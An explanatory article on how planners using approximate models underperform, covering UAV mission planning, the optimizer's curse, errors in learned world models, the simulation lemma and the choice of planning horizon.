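# Robustness and performance when planners rely on approximate models

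## What does a planner's model leave out, and how is the gap measured?

In robotics and operations research, planning means choosing actions in advance by predicting their results. A planner is the procedure, usually a computer program, that chooses the actions. It makes its predictions with a model, a description of the system that gives the likely result of each action. The model is nearly always simpler than the system, so a plan based on this approximate model can perform worse in the true system than predicted. Unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) are a clear example because they carry little fuel, wind pushes them around, and a wrong prediction can lead to the loss of the aircraft.

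### Models, policies and values

The standard mathematical form for such a model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation, such as a UAV's position, its remaining fuel and the time. In each state, the planner chooses from a set of actions. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward gives the points earned or lost in that transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so anything from the past that still matters, such as a damaged sensor, has to be part of the state.

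In an MDP a plan takes the form of a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. A fixed list of moves would be useless after the first gust of wind, whereas a policy also covers the states that a UAV reaches by accident. The value of a policy π is the total reward that it earns on average:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest value. Dynamic programming does this exactly, by computing each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

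### Why planners simplify

Dynamic programming has to consider every state, and each added vehicle multiplies the number of states. Redding (2011), in the MIT doctoral thesis *Approximate Multi-Agent Planning in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, planned a mission in which UAVs keep watch over an area and return to base for fuel. The thesis's state counts imply 73 combinations of location, fuel level and health per UAV. Three UAVs therefore have 73³ = 389,017 joint states, and the exact plan took 18 minutes to compute. Adding a fourth UAV raised the number of states to 28,398,241 and the computing time to three weeks.

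Redding let each UAV keep a full model of itself and only a rough model of its teammates. This reduced the four-UAV problem to 15,768 states and 2.8 seconds of computation. With three UAVs, where the exact plan was available for comparison, the simplification raised the mission's cost by roughly 10%.

Geramifard, Redding and How had the same problem in *Intelligent Cooperative Control Architecture*. Dynamic programming took about a day on a two-UAV mission with more than 100 million state-action pairs, and they could not run it on a larger mission with about 9 billion. Computers have become faster since then, but going from three UAVs to four multiplied Redding's computing time by about 1,700. A computer a thousand times faster would therefore still need more time for four UAVs than the original needed for three.

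### Where the errors come from

Some of the error is deliberate. The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), an auction method by which agents divide tasks among themselves without a central planner, uses a deterministic model. To apply it, Geramifard and colleagues replaced random outcomes with their averages, so an 80% chance of earning 100 points became a certain 80 points. The average is correct for a single visit to a single target, but it removes the difference between the good outcome and the bad one. In their missions, a UAV that earned nothing at a target could try again, and two UAVs that arrived together had a better chance of the reward than one. The model omits both effects because it treats the 80 points as certain.

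A model can also have parameter errors, which are wrong numbers in a model whose form is right. *UAV Cooperative Control with Stochastic Risk Models* (Geramifard, Redding and colleagues, 2011) lists a vehicle's minimum turn radius, its fuel burn rate and the probability of motor failure as typical cases. In an example from Redding, each UAV in an auction calculated every bid from its estimated cruise speed, and each task had a 15-second window. A UAV with a wrong estimate arrived outside the window and earned less than its bid had assumed.

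A wrong parameter value can do harm whether it is too high or too low. In Redding's surveillance mission, a UAV burned fuel at the normal rate with some probability and at twice that rate otherwise. If the planner overestimates the probability of normal burn, UAVs run out of fuel more often, while an underestimate makes them return to base early and waste fuel on extra trips.

A model can also omit a source of uncertainty altogether. In one set of simulations, Geramifard and colleagues gave each UAV a 5% chance, on every leg of its route, of burning fuel without moving. The planner's model did not include this possibility. CBBA accepted only routes that left enough fuel to get home, so according to the model no UAV could be lost. In the simulated true system, 26% of missions failed because a UAV ran out of fuel or was not back at base by the end. If two UAVs fly eight legs each, the chance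 that at least one of them burns fuel without moving at some point is 56%. A separate safety check did not help because it used the same model.

Whether an error counts as a wrong number or a missing feature depends on how the modeller wrote the model. A model with no term for wind has a structural error, because no choice of numbers will make it match a windy world. If the modeller adds a term for wind strength but sets it to zero, the predictions are just as wrong, but the cause is now a parameter error, which data from a few flights could correct. Omitted uncertainty and deliberate simplification are usually structural errors, although a modeller who simplifies deliberately knows what is missing.

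### Two measures of the shortfall

Suppose the planner has chosen a policy π. Its promised value, V̂(π), is the score that the approximate model predicts for it. Its realised value, V(π), is the average score of the same policy in the true system. Write π* for the best policy that exists in the true system. Two quantities then describe what went wrong:

- expectation gap = V̂(π) − V(π)
- plan loss = V(π*) − V(π)

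The gap is the average performance the model predicts for a plan minus the plan's average performance in the real system. The loss is how much worse that plan performs on average in the real system than the optimal plan, π*. The loss is never negative, because no plan outperforms π* there, but the gap can be negative if the model is too pessimistic. Because both measures are averages, losing a single UAV is little evidence about either. Some flights will end badly even when the model gets every probability right and the gap is zero.

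The gap between the chosen plan's predicted and true scores is different from the loss, which is how far its true score falls below the best available. Either can be zero when the other is not. Suppose a model ignores a headwind that lowers every route's score by 3 points. It predicts 10 for the northern route and 8 for the southern one, but the true scores are 7 and 5. The gap is 3, but the loss is zero because the error didn't change the ranking of the routes, so the planner still picked the better one. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 7 for the northern route but overestimates the danger of a valley, predicting 4 for a valley route that would really score 9. The planner picks the northern route and scores 7 as predicted, so the gap is zero, but the loss is 2 because the valley route would have scored 9.

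The valley case is more awkward in practice because it doesn't show up in the flight records. Anyone who has the prediction can measure the gap by carrying out the plan enough times. Redding did this in the cruise-speed example by plotting the running total of expected minus actual score over the mission. But the loss depends on plans that nobody flew. To measure it, a researcher needs the true model and enough computing time to solve it, which were usually unavailable to begin with.

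Geramifard and colleagues could measure the plan loss exactly for the smaller of their missions, in a version where movement was reliable and only the rewards were random. The best possible policy scored 635 on average and CBBA's plans scored 507, a loss of 128 points. For the mission with 9 billion state-action pairs, the best possible score is unknown. CBBA averaged 884 there, and a policy improved by the learning architecture built around it averaged 993, so the loss was at least about 109 points, subject to sampling error. Theory can put an upper bound on the loss without solving the true system, under assumptions about how wrong the model is.

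An over-cautious model can also cause a loss. In a small grid problem from the same paper, a policy designed for strong wind took a long, safe route to one of two goals, but the wind interfered with only 20% of moves. Methods that learned from experience scored better, so the policy had a plan loss, even though a model with too much wind would, if anything, have underestimated how well the policy would do.

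### A worked example: the windy grid

The clearest illustration is another grid by Geramifard and colleagues, from 2011. A UAV must fly from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, and some cells are danger zones that destroy it on entry. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, but 30% of the time the wind pushes it into a random free neighbouring cell instead. The UAV earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 1 point for entering a danger zone, and loses 0.001 points for every other move.

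The first policy came from running dynamic programming on a model without wind. It takes the shortest path that doesn't enter a danger zone, and passes right beside several of them. This is correct given the model, because without wind a cell next to a danger zone is as safe as any other, and each extra step in a detour adds a penalty of 0.001 with no benefit.

With wind, the same cells are dangerous. Suppose the wind picks among four neighbouring cells and one of them is a danger zone. Each step there carries a 7.5% risk of destruction (30% divided by four), so a UAV that takes ten such steps has a 46% chance of surviving them. The paper reports that the true values of the states along the route reflect this risk, jumping each time the UAV gets away from a cell beside a danger zone.

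They then ran dynamic programming again with the wind included. The new policy makes wider turns and takes a longer path because the rewards penalize destruction much more than extra steps. Being destroyed instead of arriving lowers the reward by 2 points, so, ignoring discounting, an extra step is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of destruction by at least 0.05 percentage points.

The policy planned without wind reached the goal in 29% of runs, and the policy planned with wind in 80%. Success rate is a convenient score here because the penalty for each move is so small that reaching the goal is almost all that counts. Nothing can divert the UAV in the windless model, so the predicted success rate is 100%.

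| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Promised by the windless model | 100% |
| Realised by the windless plan | 29% |
| Realised by the best plan | 80% |

The expectation gap is 100 − 29 = 71 points and the plan loss is 80 − 29 = 51 points. Better planning could have recovered those 51 points, but only a more accurate prediction of performance could have removed the other 20 points of the gap, because even the best policy loses one UAV in five to the wind.

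The example is a toy problem chosen to make a point. The model leaves out a large effect, the wind's 30% chance of sending each move astray, and the danger zones lie close to the shortest path. With no danger zones nearby, leaving out the wind would have added a few extra steps.

### Robustness and performance

Performance is the value a plan delivers when conditions match the model, and robustness is how well that value holds up when they do not. The two can conflict because the nominal plan, the one that is best if the approximate model is exactly right, gains nothing from reserves that are useless in the model. If the model treats fuel burn as certain, fuel left at the end could have been used to visit another target. If it assumes no wind, keeping extra distance from a danger zone wastes time. A plan that keeps such reserves scores lower in the model, so a planner that considers only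 that score will reject it. When several plans tie for the best score, however, the planner can choose the most robust of them without giving up any performance.

The UAVs that sometimes burned fuel without moving give an idea of the size of the trade-off. Geramifard and colleagues compared the ordinary version of CBBA, which planned with all the fuel on board, with a cautious version. The cautious version planned as if each UAV had three fewer units of fuel, and gave units back one at a time to any UAV left without a workable plan. It failed in 0.2% of missions and scored 358 on average. The ordinary version failed in 26% and scored 452, even after a penalty of 800 points for each failure. Its lead depends heavily on that penalty. With a penalty of about 1,170 points, the same plans would have scored equally, and with any larger penalty the cautious version would have been ahead. An operator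 with cheap drones and one with a single expensive aircraft could therefore reasonably choose different plans.

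## Why do chosen plans usually deliver less than the model promised?

A model that ignores wind overrates most plans, so they fall short of its predictions. But a chosen plan also tends to fall short when the model's estimates are too low as often as they are too high. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and a plan is more likely to have the highest estimate if the model has overestimated it. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

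### Why the highest estimate is too high

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has two equally good options. Suppose two routes are each worth 10 points, and each estimate is equally likely to be 9 or 11. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is 11 in 75% of cases, and the planner chooses a route with that estimate. The estimated value of the chosen route therefore averages 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 9 = 10.5, but its actual value is always 10.

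Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers any number of options. Let π̂ be the plan with the highest promised value and π* the candidate with the highest true value. Then

V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − V(π*)

The left side is the expectation gap of the chosen plan. The first inequality holds because no plan has a higher promised value than π̂, and the second because no candidate has a higher true value than π*. The right side is the estimation error of one fixed plan, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The average gap is therefore at least zero. It is zero only if the same plan, one of those with the highest true value, has the highest promised value whatever the errors are.

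If the estimates are unbiased, the average gap is also at least as large as the average plan loss, measured against the best candidate, because V̂(π̂) is never below V̂(π*), which averages V(π*). The average gap is therefore an upper bound on the average loss. For example, if an operator's missions fall short of their predicted values by 2 points on average, better choices among the same candidates would have gained at most 2 points on average. The bound fails in the earlier valley example, where the model underestimated the best route.

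### How the gap grows with the number of options

Smith and Winkler calculated how much the highest estimate overstates an option's value when all the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average overstatement is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives 2.51 for 100 options and 3.24 for 1,000. These figures scale with the standard deviation, so if it is 20 points, the highest-rated of ten plans is overrated by about 31 points on average.

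If each of n independent estimates has probability F(x) of being below x, the probability that all of them are below x is F(x)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as n grows, so the highest estimate tends to be higher when there are more estimates.

This case has no plan loss because all the options are equally good. Now suppose the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the chosen plan's estimated lead over a typical plan is then real and half is error. The best of ten plans is predicted to score 2.18 points more than a typical plan and actually scores 1.09 more. The best of 100 is predicted to score 3.55 more and actually scores 1.77 more. Searching more plans widens the gap between predicted and actual scores here, but it still finds better plans.

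A larger search can lead to a worse result when the model is much less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose that one plan in 100 has an error with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. A search over ten plans usually includes none of these, so the chosen plan still delivers about 1.1 points more than a typical plan. A search over 1,000 plans includes about ten of them, and one of the ten is usually chosen because its error is so large. That plan delivers only about 0.3 points more than a typical plan.

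### When the curse is weak or absent

With only one option there is no selection, so an unbiased estimate stays unbiased. The curse also disappears if all options share the same error. In the two-route example, if the estimates are either both 9 or both 11, the promised value still averages the correct 10. Smith and Winkler give the example of different ways to develop an oil field, which all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there. Partly shared errors reduce the effect, and errors that tend to go in opposite directions increase it.

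A shared error can still cause a gap if it is biased, as the unmodelled headwind did in the earlier example. That shortfall would have been the same for a route picked at random, so the planner's choice did not cause it.

The effect is also small when one option is much better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, consider three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and the same errors as before. When Δ is 1, the planner picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. When Δ is 3, it picks the best option 98% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.07 on average. Because of a simulation error, the 2006 paper understated the effect, giving 0.22 when Δ is 1.

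### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how good plans of this kind usually are. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate's error is normal with standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

m + w(V̂ − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

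This moves, or "shrinks", every estimate toward the prior mean, and noisier estimates move further. Suppose routes in an area are worth 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A new route has an estimate of 70 with an error of 20, and a familiar route has an estimate of 64 with an error of 5. The weight w is 0.2 for the new route and 0.8 for the familiar one, so the corrected estimates are 54 and 61.2. The planner should now choose the familiar route, although its original estimate was lower. If both estimates had been equally noisy, the correction would have lowered both but kept their order.

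The corrected estimate is the average true value of a plan, given all the original estimates. The planner's choice depends only on those estimates, so it gives no further information about the errors, and the average gap between the chosen plan's corrected estimate and its true value is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, also proves that choosing by the corrected estimates gives a realised value at least as high on average as choosing by the original ones.

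Both results require the right prior and the right error sizes. If the prior is much too wide, w is close to 1 and the correction does almost nothing. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the planner would get these distributions. Smith and Winkler's hierarchical prior is a partial answer, since it uses the estimates themselves to help set the mean toward which they shrink. An operator with records from hundreds of similar missions can also estimate the distributions from those records, but an operator planning a new kind of mission has much less evidence.

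The planner can also choose a plan with one set of estimates and calculate its promised value from a second, independent set. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that this also removes the bias and needs no prior, but the planner uses only part of its data to choose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several methods of this kind. Cross-fitting, which chooses with one part of the data, values the choice with another, and then swaps the parts, works best when the options are similar. Resampling methods often have a lower mean squared error when the differences are moderate.

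The errors in the second set of estimates must be independent of those in the first. Running the winning plan again in the same simulator removes the effect of luck in the first simulated runs, but if the simulator's fuel burn rate is wrong, it will be wrong in both sets of runs. Only different data or test flights can correct that error.

### Sequences of actions

A planner that chooses a sequence of actions makes many selections, and each can add to the overestimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, illustrates this with a decision tree in which chance determines which of many two-way choices the planner faces. If the planner takes the higher estimate at each choice and averages these estimates, it overestimates the value of the whole tree. The choices themselves may still be sensible, according to the post.

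Dynamic programming also tends to overestimate values when its inputs are noisy, because it calculates the value of a state from the highest estimated value among the available actions. Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience, has the same bias. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning reduces this bias by learning two sets of values from different data, then using one set to pick the best action and the other to estimate that action's value.

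Learned models make the problem worse because their accuracy varies so much. A model trained on recorded flights may be accurate for ordinary manoeuvres and badly wrong for ones that nobody has tried. A planner that searches widely will consider many untried sequences, and some will look excellent only because the model is wrong about them. Errors can also accumulate over a long sequence, since each prediction is the starting point for the next.

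### Early work on flawed learned models

In *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie (2017) studied models that could not represent the true system however much data they had. One was tested on Shooter, a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot costs 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in line with the target's bullseye earns another 10. The bullseyes move from side to side, but the model predicted each frame from the current one alone, so it could not determine which way a bullseye in the centre was moving.

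This flaw ruined the model's plans, even though a player can score without hitting the bullseyes. The model's wrong guess produced an image unlike any in its training data, and its predictions from that image were even worse. After a few steps the predicted targets usually disappeared, so the model was useless for planning despite having the lowest possible error for one-step predictions. The model was too pessimistic about shooting, so the harm came from missed opportunities rather than from overestimating what a plan would deliver.

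Talvitie's remedy, hallucinated training, runs the model alongside the real game and trains it to predict the next real frame even when its input is one of its own flawed frames. The model then learns to recover from its mistakes. The method can go wrong if the real system is random. If a coin lands heads in the real system and tails in a perfect model, training counts the difference as an error and adjusts the model to correct it.

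Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, found a related problem with rewards. A flawed model can produce images that never occur in the game, such as a partly destroyed target, and a reward function that is correct for every real image can still give these any score. In the experiments, planning with such a reward function could fail catastrophically, while learning rewards for the model's flawed images could greatly improve the results.

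An alternative is selective planning, which uses the model only where its predictions are likely to be right. A common method is to train several models and penalize plans on which they disagree. Disagreement helps detect errors caused by a lack of training data, because the models tend to make different predictions where data is scarce. It is poor at detecting structural errors, because models that all predict from a single frame can all be wrong about the bullseye in the same way.

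### Experiments with learned world models since 2025

Recent experiments use world models, neural networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. The networks in these experiments work with compact numerical descriptions of images. The planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to it, so a smaller predicted distance corresponds to a higher promised value.

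*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of searching for a plan. Gradient-based planning starts with one random sequence of actions and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most reduces the predicted cost. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples many sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, and samples new ones similar to them. On 50 examples from a maze task, the gradient method steadily reduced the predicted cost but not the true one. CEM reduced both, with almost no gap between them.

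One remedy was to run the gradient planner's action sequences in a simulator and train the model on what happened, which should have corrected its errors on unfamiliar sequences. The other was adversarial training, which trains the model on examples with small changes chosen to increase its error as much as possible. The table gives success rates when the planner could replan during execution.

| Task | Gradient planning | After training on simulated plans | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
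|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze (navigation) | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall (navigation) | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PushT (pushing an object) | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Reacher (moving an arm) | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Agrawal and colleagues found that training on simulated plans helped on only one of the three tasks where they tried it, and they conclude that more data alone will not make gradient planning reliable. Adversarial training made the predicted cost change more smoothly as the actions changed, which they think made it easier for the planner to find plans that also worked in the simulator.

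CEM's small gap in the maze does not carry over to every task. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran CEM for 30 rounds of 300 action sequences each. After every round, they tested the current plan in a simulator from the original starting point, without replanning. On 148 problems in the Wall task, where an agent must go through a door into another room, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It fell to 39% after 30 rounds and, in a longer search, to 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose.

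Later plans failed on problems that the planner had already solved. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the Wall problems that at least one earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues repeated the test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems solved earlier, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. CEM had no such failures in the maze task with the same type of world model that Agrawal and colleagues had used, so the two papers agree on that case.

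At round 10 of the search on Wall, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44% did, so most of the apparent advantage of one plan over another was model error.

Tian and colleagues traced the errors on Wall to a fault in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both, so it predicted only half the actual change in the agent's position, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The usual check of prediction accuracy missed the fault because the model's error on its validation data looked normal.

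The model's predictions were little help in identifying bad plans. Given one failing and one successful plan on Wall, the predicted cost ranked them correctly only 51% of the time. Tian and colleagues therefore added what they call a round-trip check, which uses a small network trained to infer the actions that should connect the predicted states. The world model predicts one state for every five actions, so the network estimates the sum of the five, and the planner penalizes plans whose summed actions do not match its estimate.

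| Planning on Wall without replanning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| CEM after 30 rounds | 39% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Search stopped at the best round | 56% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Original model further trained on corrected positions | 82% |

Penalizing disagreement helped, but less than the round-trip check. One likely reason is that models trained on the same faulty positions can agree on the same mistake. Stopping early also helped, although the 56% is a best case because the stopping point was chosen using the test results.

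Replanning hid most of the problem on Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. After its second plan, CEM succeeded on 88% of problems without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

The check did not significantly improve any of the six planners that had rarely lost solved problems, and it lowered one planner on PushT from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore suggest first testing the planner on about 50 problems by carrying out its plan after every round. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real UAV each test could destroy an aircraft.

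## How does the loss grow with model error and planning horizon?

A small model error can cause a large error in a plan's predicted value, because the model error recurs at every step. The simulation lemma bounds the total error. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the lemma for a learning agent that had to decide when it had visited a state often enough to rely on its estimates there. That version bounds the error in each transition probability separately, and it requires greater accuracy as the number of states grows. Later versions bound the error in the whole distribution of next states, so their formulas don't include the number of states.

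### The simulation lemma

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ. A policy's value is then at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which it reaches by earning 1 at every step. This quantity is also called the effective horizon, because it is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the planner. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the maximum value is 100.

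Two numbers describe the model's errors. The first, ε, is the largest error in the expected reward for any state and action. The second, δ, is the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, which is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong states. If δ is 0.005, the model misplaces at most 0.5% of the probability at each step. The lemma then holds for every policy π:

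|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ ε/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)²

The proof starts from the fact that a state's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Writing this equation for the true system and for the model, and subtracting one from the other, gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

Here R and P are the true rewards and transition probabilities under the policy, R̂ and P̂ are the model's, and the sums run over all next states s′. The first term is at most ε. The second comes from misplaced probability. Moving a share δ of the probability from the best state to the worst changes the average by at most δ times the difference in their values, and that difference is at most 1/(1−γ). The third term is the same kind of error one step later. If D is the largest error in the value of any state, the third term is at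 most γD, so

D ≤ ε + γδ/(1−γ) + γD

Subtracting γD from both sides and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma.

The effective horizon is squared because a wrong transition can affect every later reward. A wrong reward adds at most ε to the gap at each step, and about 1/(1−γ) steps count. A single wrong transition puts the UAV in a different state, which can reduce the total reward by up to 1/(1−γ), and the risk of one recurs over another 1/(1−γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.005 in every reward adds at most 0.5 points to the gap, while an error of the same size in the transitions can add 0.99 × 0.005 / 0.01² = 49.5 points.

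### From prediction error to plan loss

The lemma compares one policy in two systems, whereas plan loss compares two policies in the true system. Adding and subtracting the promised values of the nominal plan π̂ and the best plan π* splits the loss into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because the model assigns π̂ the highest value. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the model underestimates the best plan plus the amount by which it overestimates the chosen one. In the earlier valley example, the model underestimated the valley route by 5 points and was right about the northern route. The middle bracket was 4 − 7 = −3, so the loss was 5 − 3 + 0 = 2.

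If the lemma limits each prediction error to 49.5 points, the plan loss is at most 99. The worst possible plan could lose only 100, so this guarantee is almost worthless. A loss can be twice as large as either error, so the doubling does not explain why the guarantee is weak. For example, if the model predicts about 10 points for two plans that are worth 12 and 8, each prediction is off by about 2, but the planner can choose the worse plan and lose 4.

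### A tight bound

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the classical bound is too loose because at each step it effectively adds δ to the chance of being in the wrong state, without limit. With δ = 0.005, this chance reaches 100% at step 200 and an impossible 200% at step 400.

A coupling argument avoids the problem. Imagine running the same policy in the true system and in the model side by side, with linked random draws. While both are in the same state, the draws can be arranged so that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1−δ. They are therefore still together after t steps with probability at least (1−δ)ᵗ. If the model's rewards are correct, the two runs earn the same until they separate, and afterwards they differ by at most 1 point per step. The average difference at step t is at most 1 − (1−δ)ᵗ, and the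 discounted sum of these differences is

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ))

In the example this is 100 − 1/0.01495 = 100 − 66.9 = 33.1 points. If the rewards are also wrong by up to ε, the runs can differ by ε even while they are together, and the numerator of the second fraction becomes 1−ε. This is Lobel and Parr's theorem, which they prove by tracking how much the two state distributions overlap. They measure transition error as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance, so 0.005 here is 0.01 in their notation.

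No smaller bound is possible from ε, δ and γ alone. Suppose a UAV earns 1 point per step, and the model omits a 0.5% chance per step of a crash that ends its earnings. The model predicts a value of 100 but the actual value is 66.9, so the gap is 33.1 points, the most the bound allows.

The bound on plan loss falls from 99 to 66.2, and a planner can come very close to losing that much. Suppose a UAV can patrol either of two areas:

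- The first area is safe and earns 1 point per step. The model wrongly predicts a 0.5% chance per step of a crash, so it values this patrol at 66.9 instead of 100.
- The second area earns 0.51 points per step and really has a 0.5% chance per step of a crash. The model replaces the crash with a 0.5% chance of finding a spot that earns 1 point per step from then on. It values this patrol at 67.2 instead of 34.1.

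The planner chooses the second area and loses 65.9 points. If δ rises to about 0.01, the bound on plan loss reaches 100, so it provides no guarantee over this horizon for a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step.

The table gives both bounds on the value error, as a share of the maximum value, for a mission with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. As before, δ = 0.005 and the rewards are correct.

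| Steps | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 24.8% | 21.2% |
| 1,000 | 250% | 80% |

The classical bound is nearly exact over short planning horizons but fails over long ones. Since the tight bound cannot be improved, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress requires training models with more attention to the errors that affect decisions.

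### When a shorter horizon gives a better plan

A planner can also reduce the effect of model error by looking less far ahead. It plans with a discount factor γ that is lower than γₑ, the one used to score the mission. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed this for models estimated from n observed transitions for each state and action. If the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1−p,

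plan loss ≤ (γₑ − γ)/((1−γₑ)(1−γ)) + (2/(1−γ)²) √( ln(2·S·A·K/p) / 2n )

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and K is the number of policies that are optimal at discount factor γ for some set of transition probabilities. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which is zero when γ = γₑ and grows as the horizon shrinks. The second term is the loss from model error, which grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data. With little data, the sum can be smallest at an intermediate horizon.

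A longer horizon also increases K. At γ = 0 the planner takes the highest immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal (if there are no ties), whatever transitions the model predicts. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and at a high enough γ at least 256 of them are optimal for some transition probabilities. A larger K can make the optimizer's curse worse.

Jiang and colleagues tested this in 2015 on 1,000 randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. For each MDP, they generated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of 10 random actions. They estimated a model from each data set, planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and evaluated the plans in the true MDP with γₑ = 0.99. In a typical MDP, the loss was high at both ends of the discount range and lowest in between. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data, but on average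 it stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps.

These MDPs suit short planning horizons. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states out of ten, so after a few steps the agent could be almost anywhere and its first action hardly matters. In contrast, a UAV that burns too much fuel early in a mission has less left for the rest of it.

The same pattern appeared when the simulator was accurate but the planner could sample only a limited number of runs. Jiang and colleagues gave a tree-search planner 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 runs on RockSample, a standard test problem in which a robot looks for valuable rocks. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward in each case, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

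An operator does not know the best horizon in advance. Jiang and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, planning with a model built from part of the data and scoring the plan in a model built from the rest. Across 10,000 random MDPs, the loss was close to that of the best fixed discount factor at every data size. The method can be biased, because a model built from a small validation set may contain too little randomness, which makes short-sighted plans score too high.

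The bound shows the direction of the trade-off, but its values are far too high. At γ = 0.6 the first term alone is 97.5 points, while the losses in the example that Jiang and colleagues plotted were at most about 5. The first term is so large because it counts every reward beyond the shorter horizon as lost. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari therefore derived bounds that depend on the problem's structure. One depends on how much changing the action can alter the next state and how much the states differ in value under the best plan.

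Suppose that changing the action shifts at most 10% of the next-state probability, and that the values of any two states differ by at most 2 points. Shortening the effective horizon from 100 steps to 50 then reduces value by at most 1.8 points, compared with 50 in the earlier bound. If actions don't affect the next state, a planner can ignore the future without losing any value.

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) extends this approach to the loss caused by model error. Its bound improves on the 2015 bound when the model is accurate enough or the planning discount factor is close to 1. Lefebvre and Durand also argue that short horizons are especially useful when the planner observes the state only partially, because its actions then have less effect on what it expects to observe next. Calculating the bound requires the true model, so they offer it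 as a guide to choosing a horizon.

### Short rollouts in learned models

Many learning systems start rollouts, which are simulated runs in a model, from states in recorded data, stop after a few steps and add an estimate of the final state's value. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that work such as *When to Trust Your Model*, by Janner and colleagues, kept rollouts below about 10 steps because the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) set the rollout length for each state according to the accumulated model error around it, and learned policies more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

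Newer results have weakened the case for a fixed short limit. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) point out that a short rollout depends heavily on the value estimate at its end, which tends to be too high. With γ = 0.99, this estimate has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps but 0.08 after 256. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, continues each rollout until several learned models disagree by more than a threshold, and its rollouts often last 64 to 512 steps.

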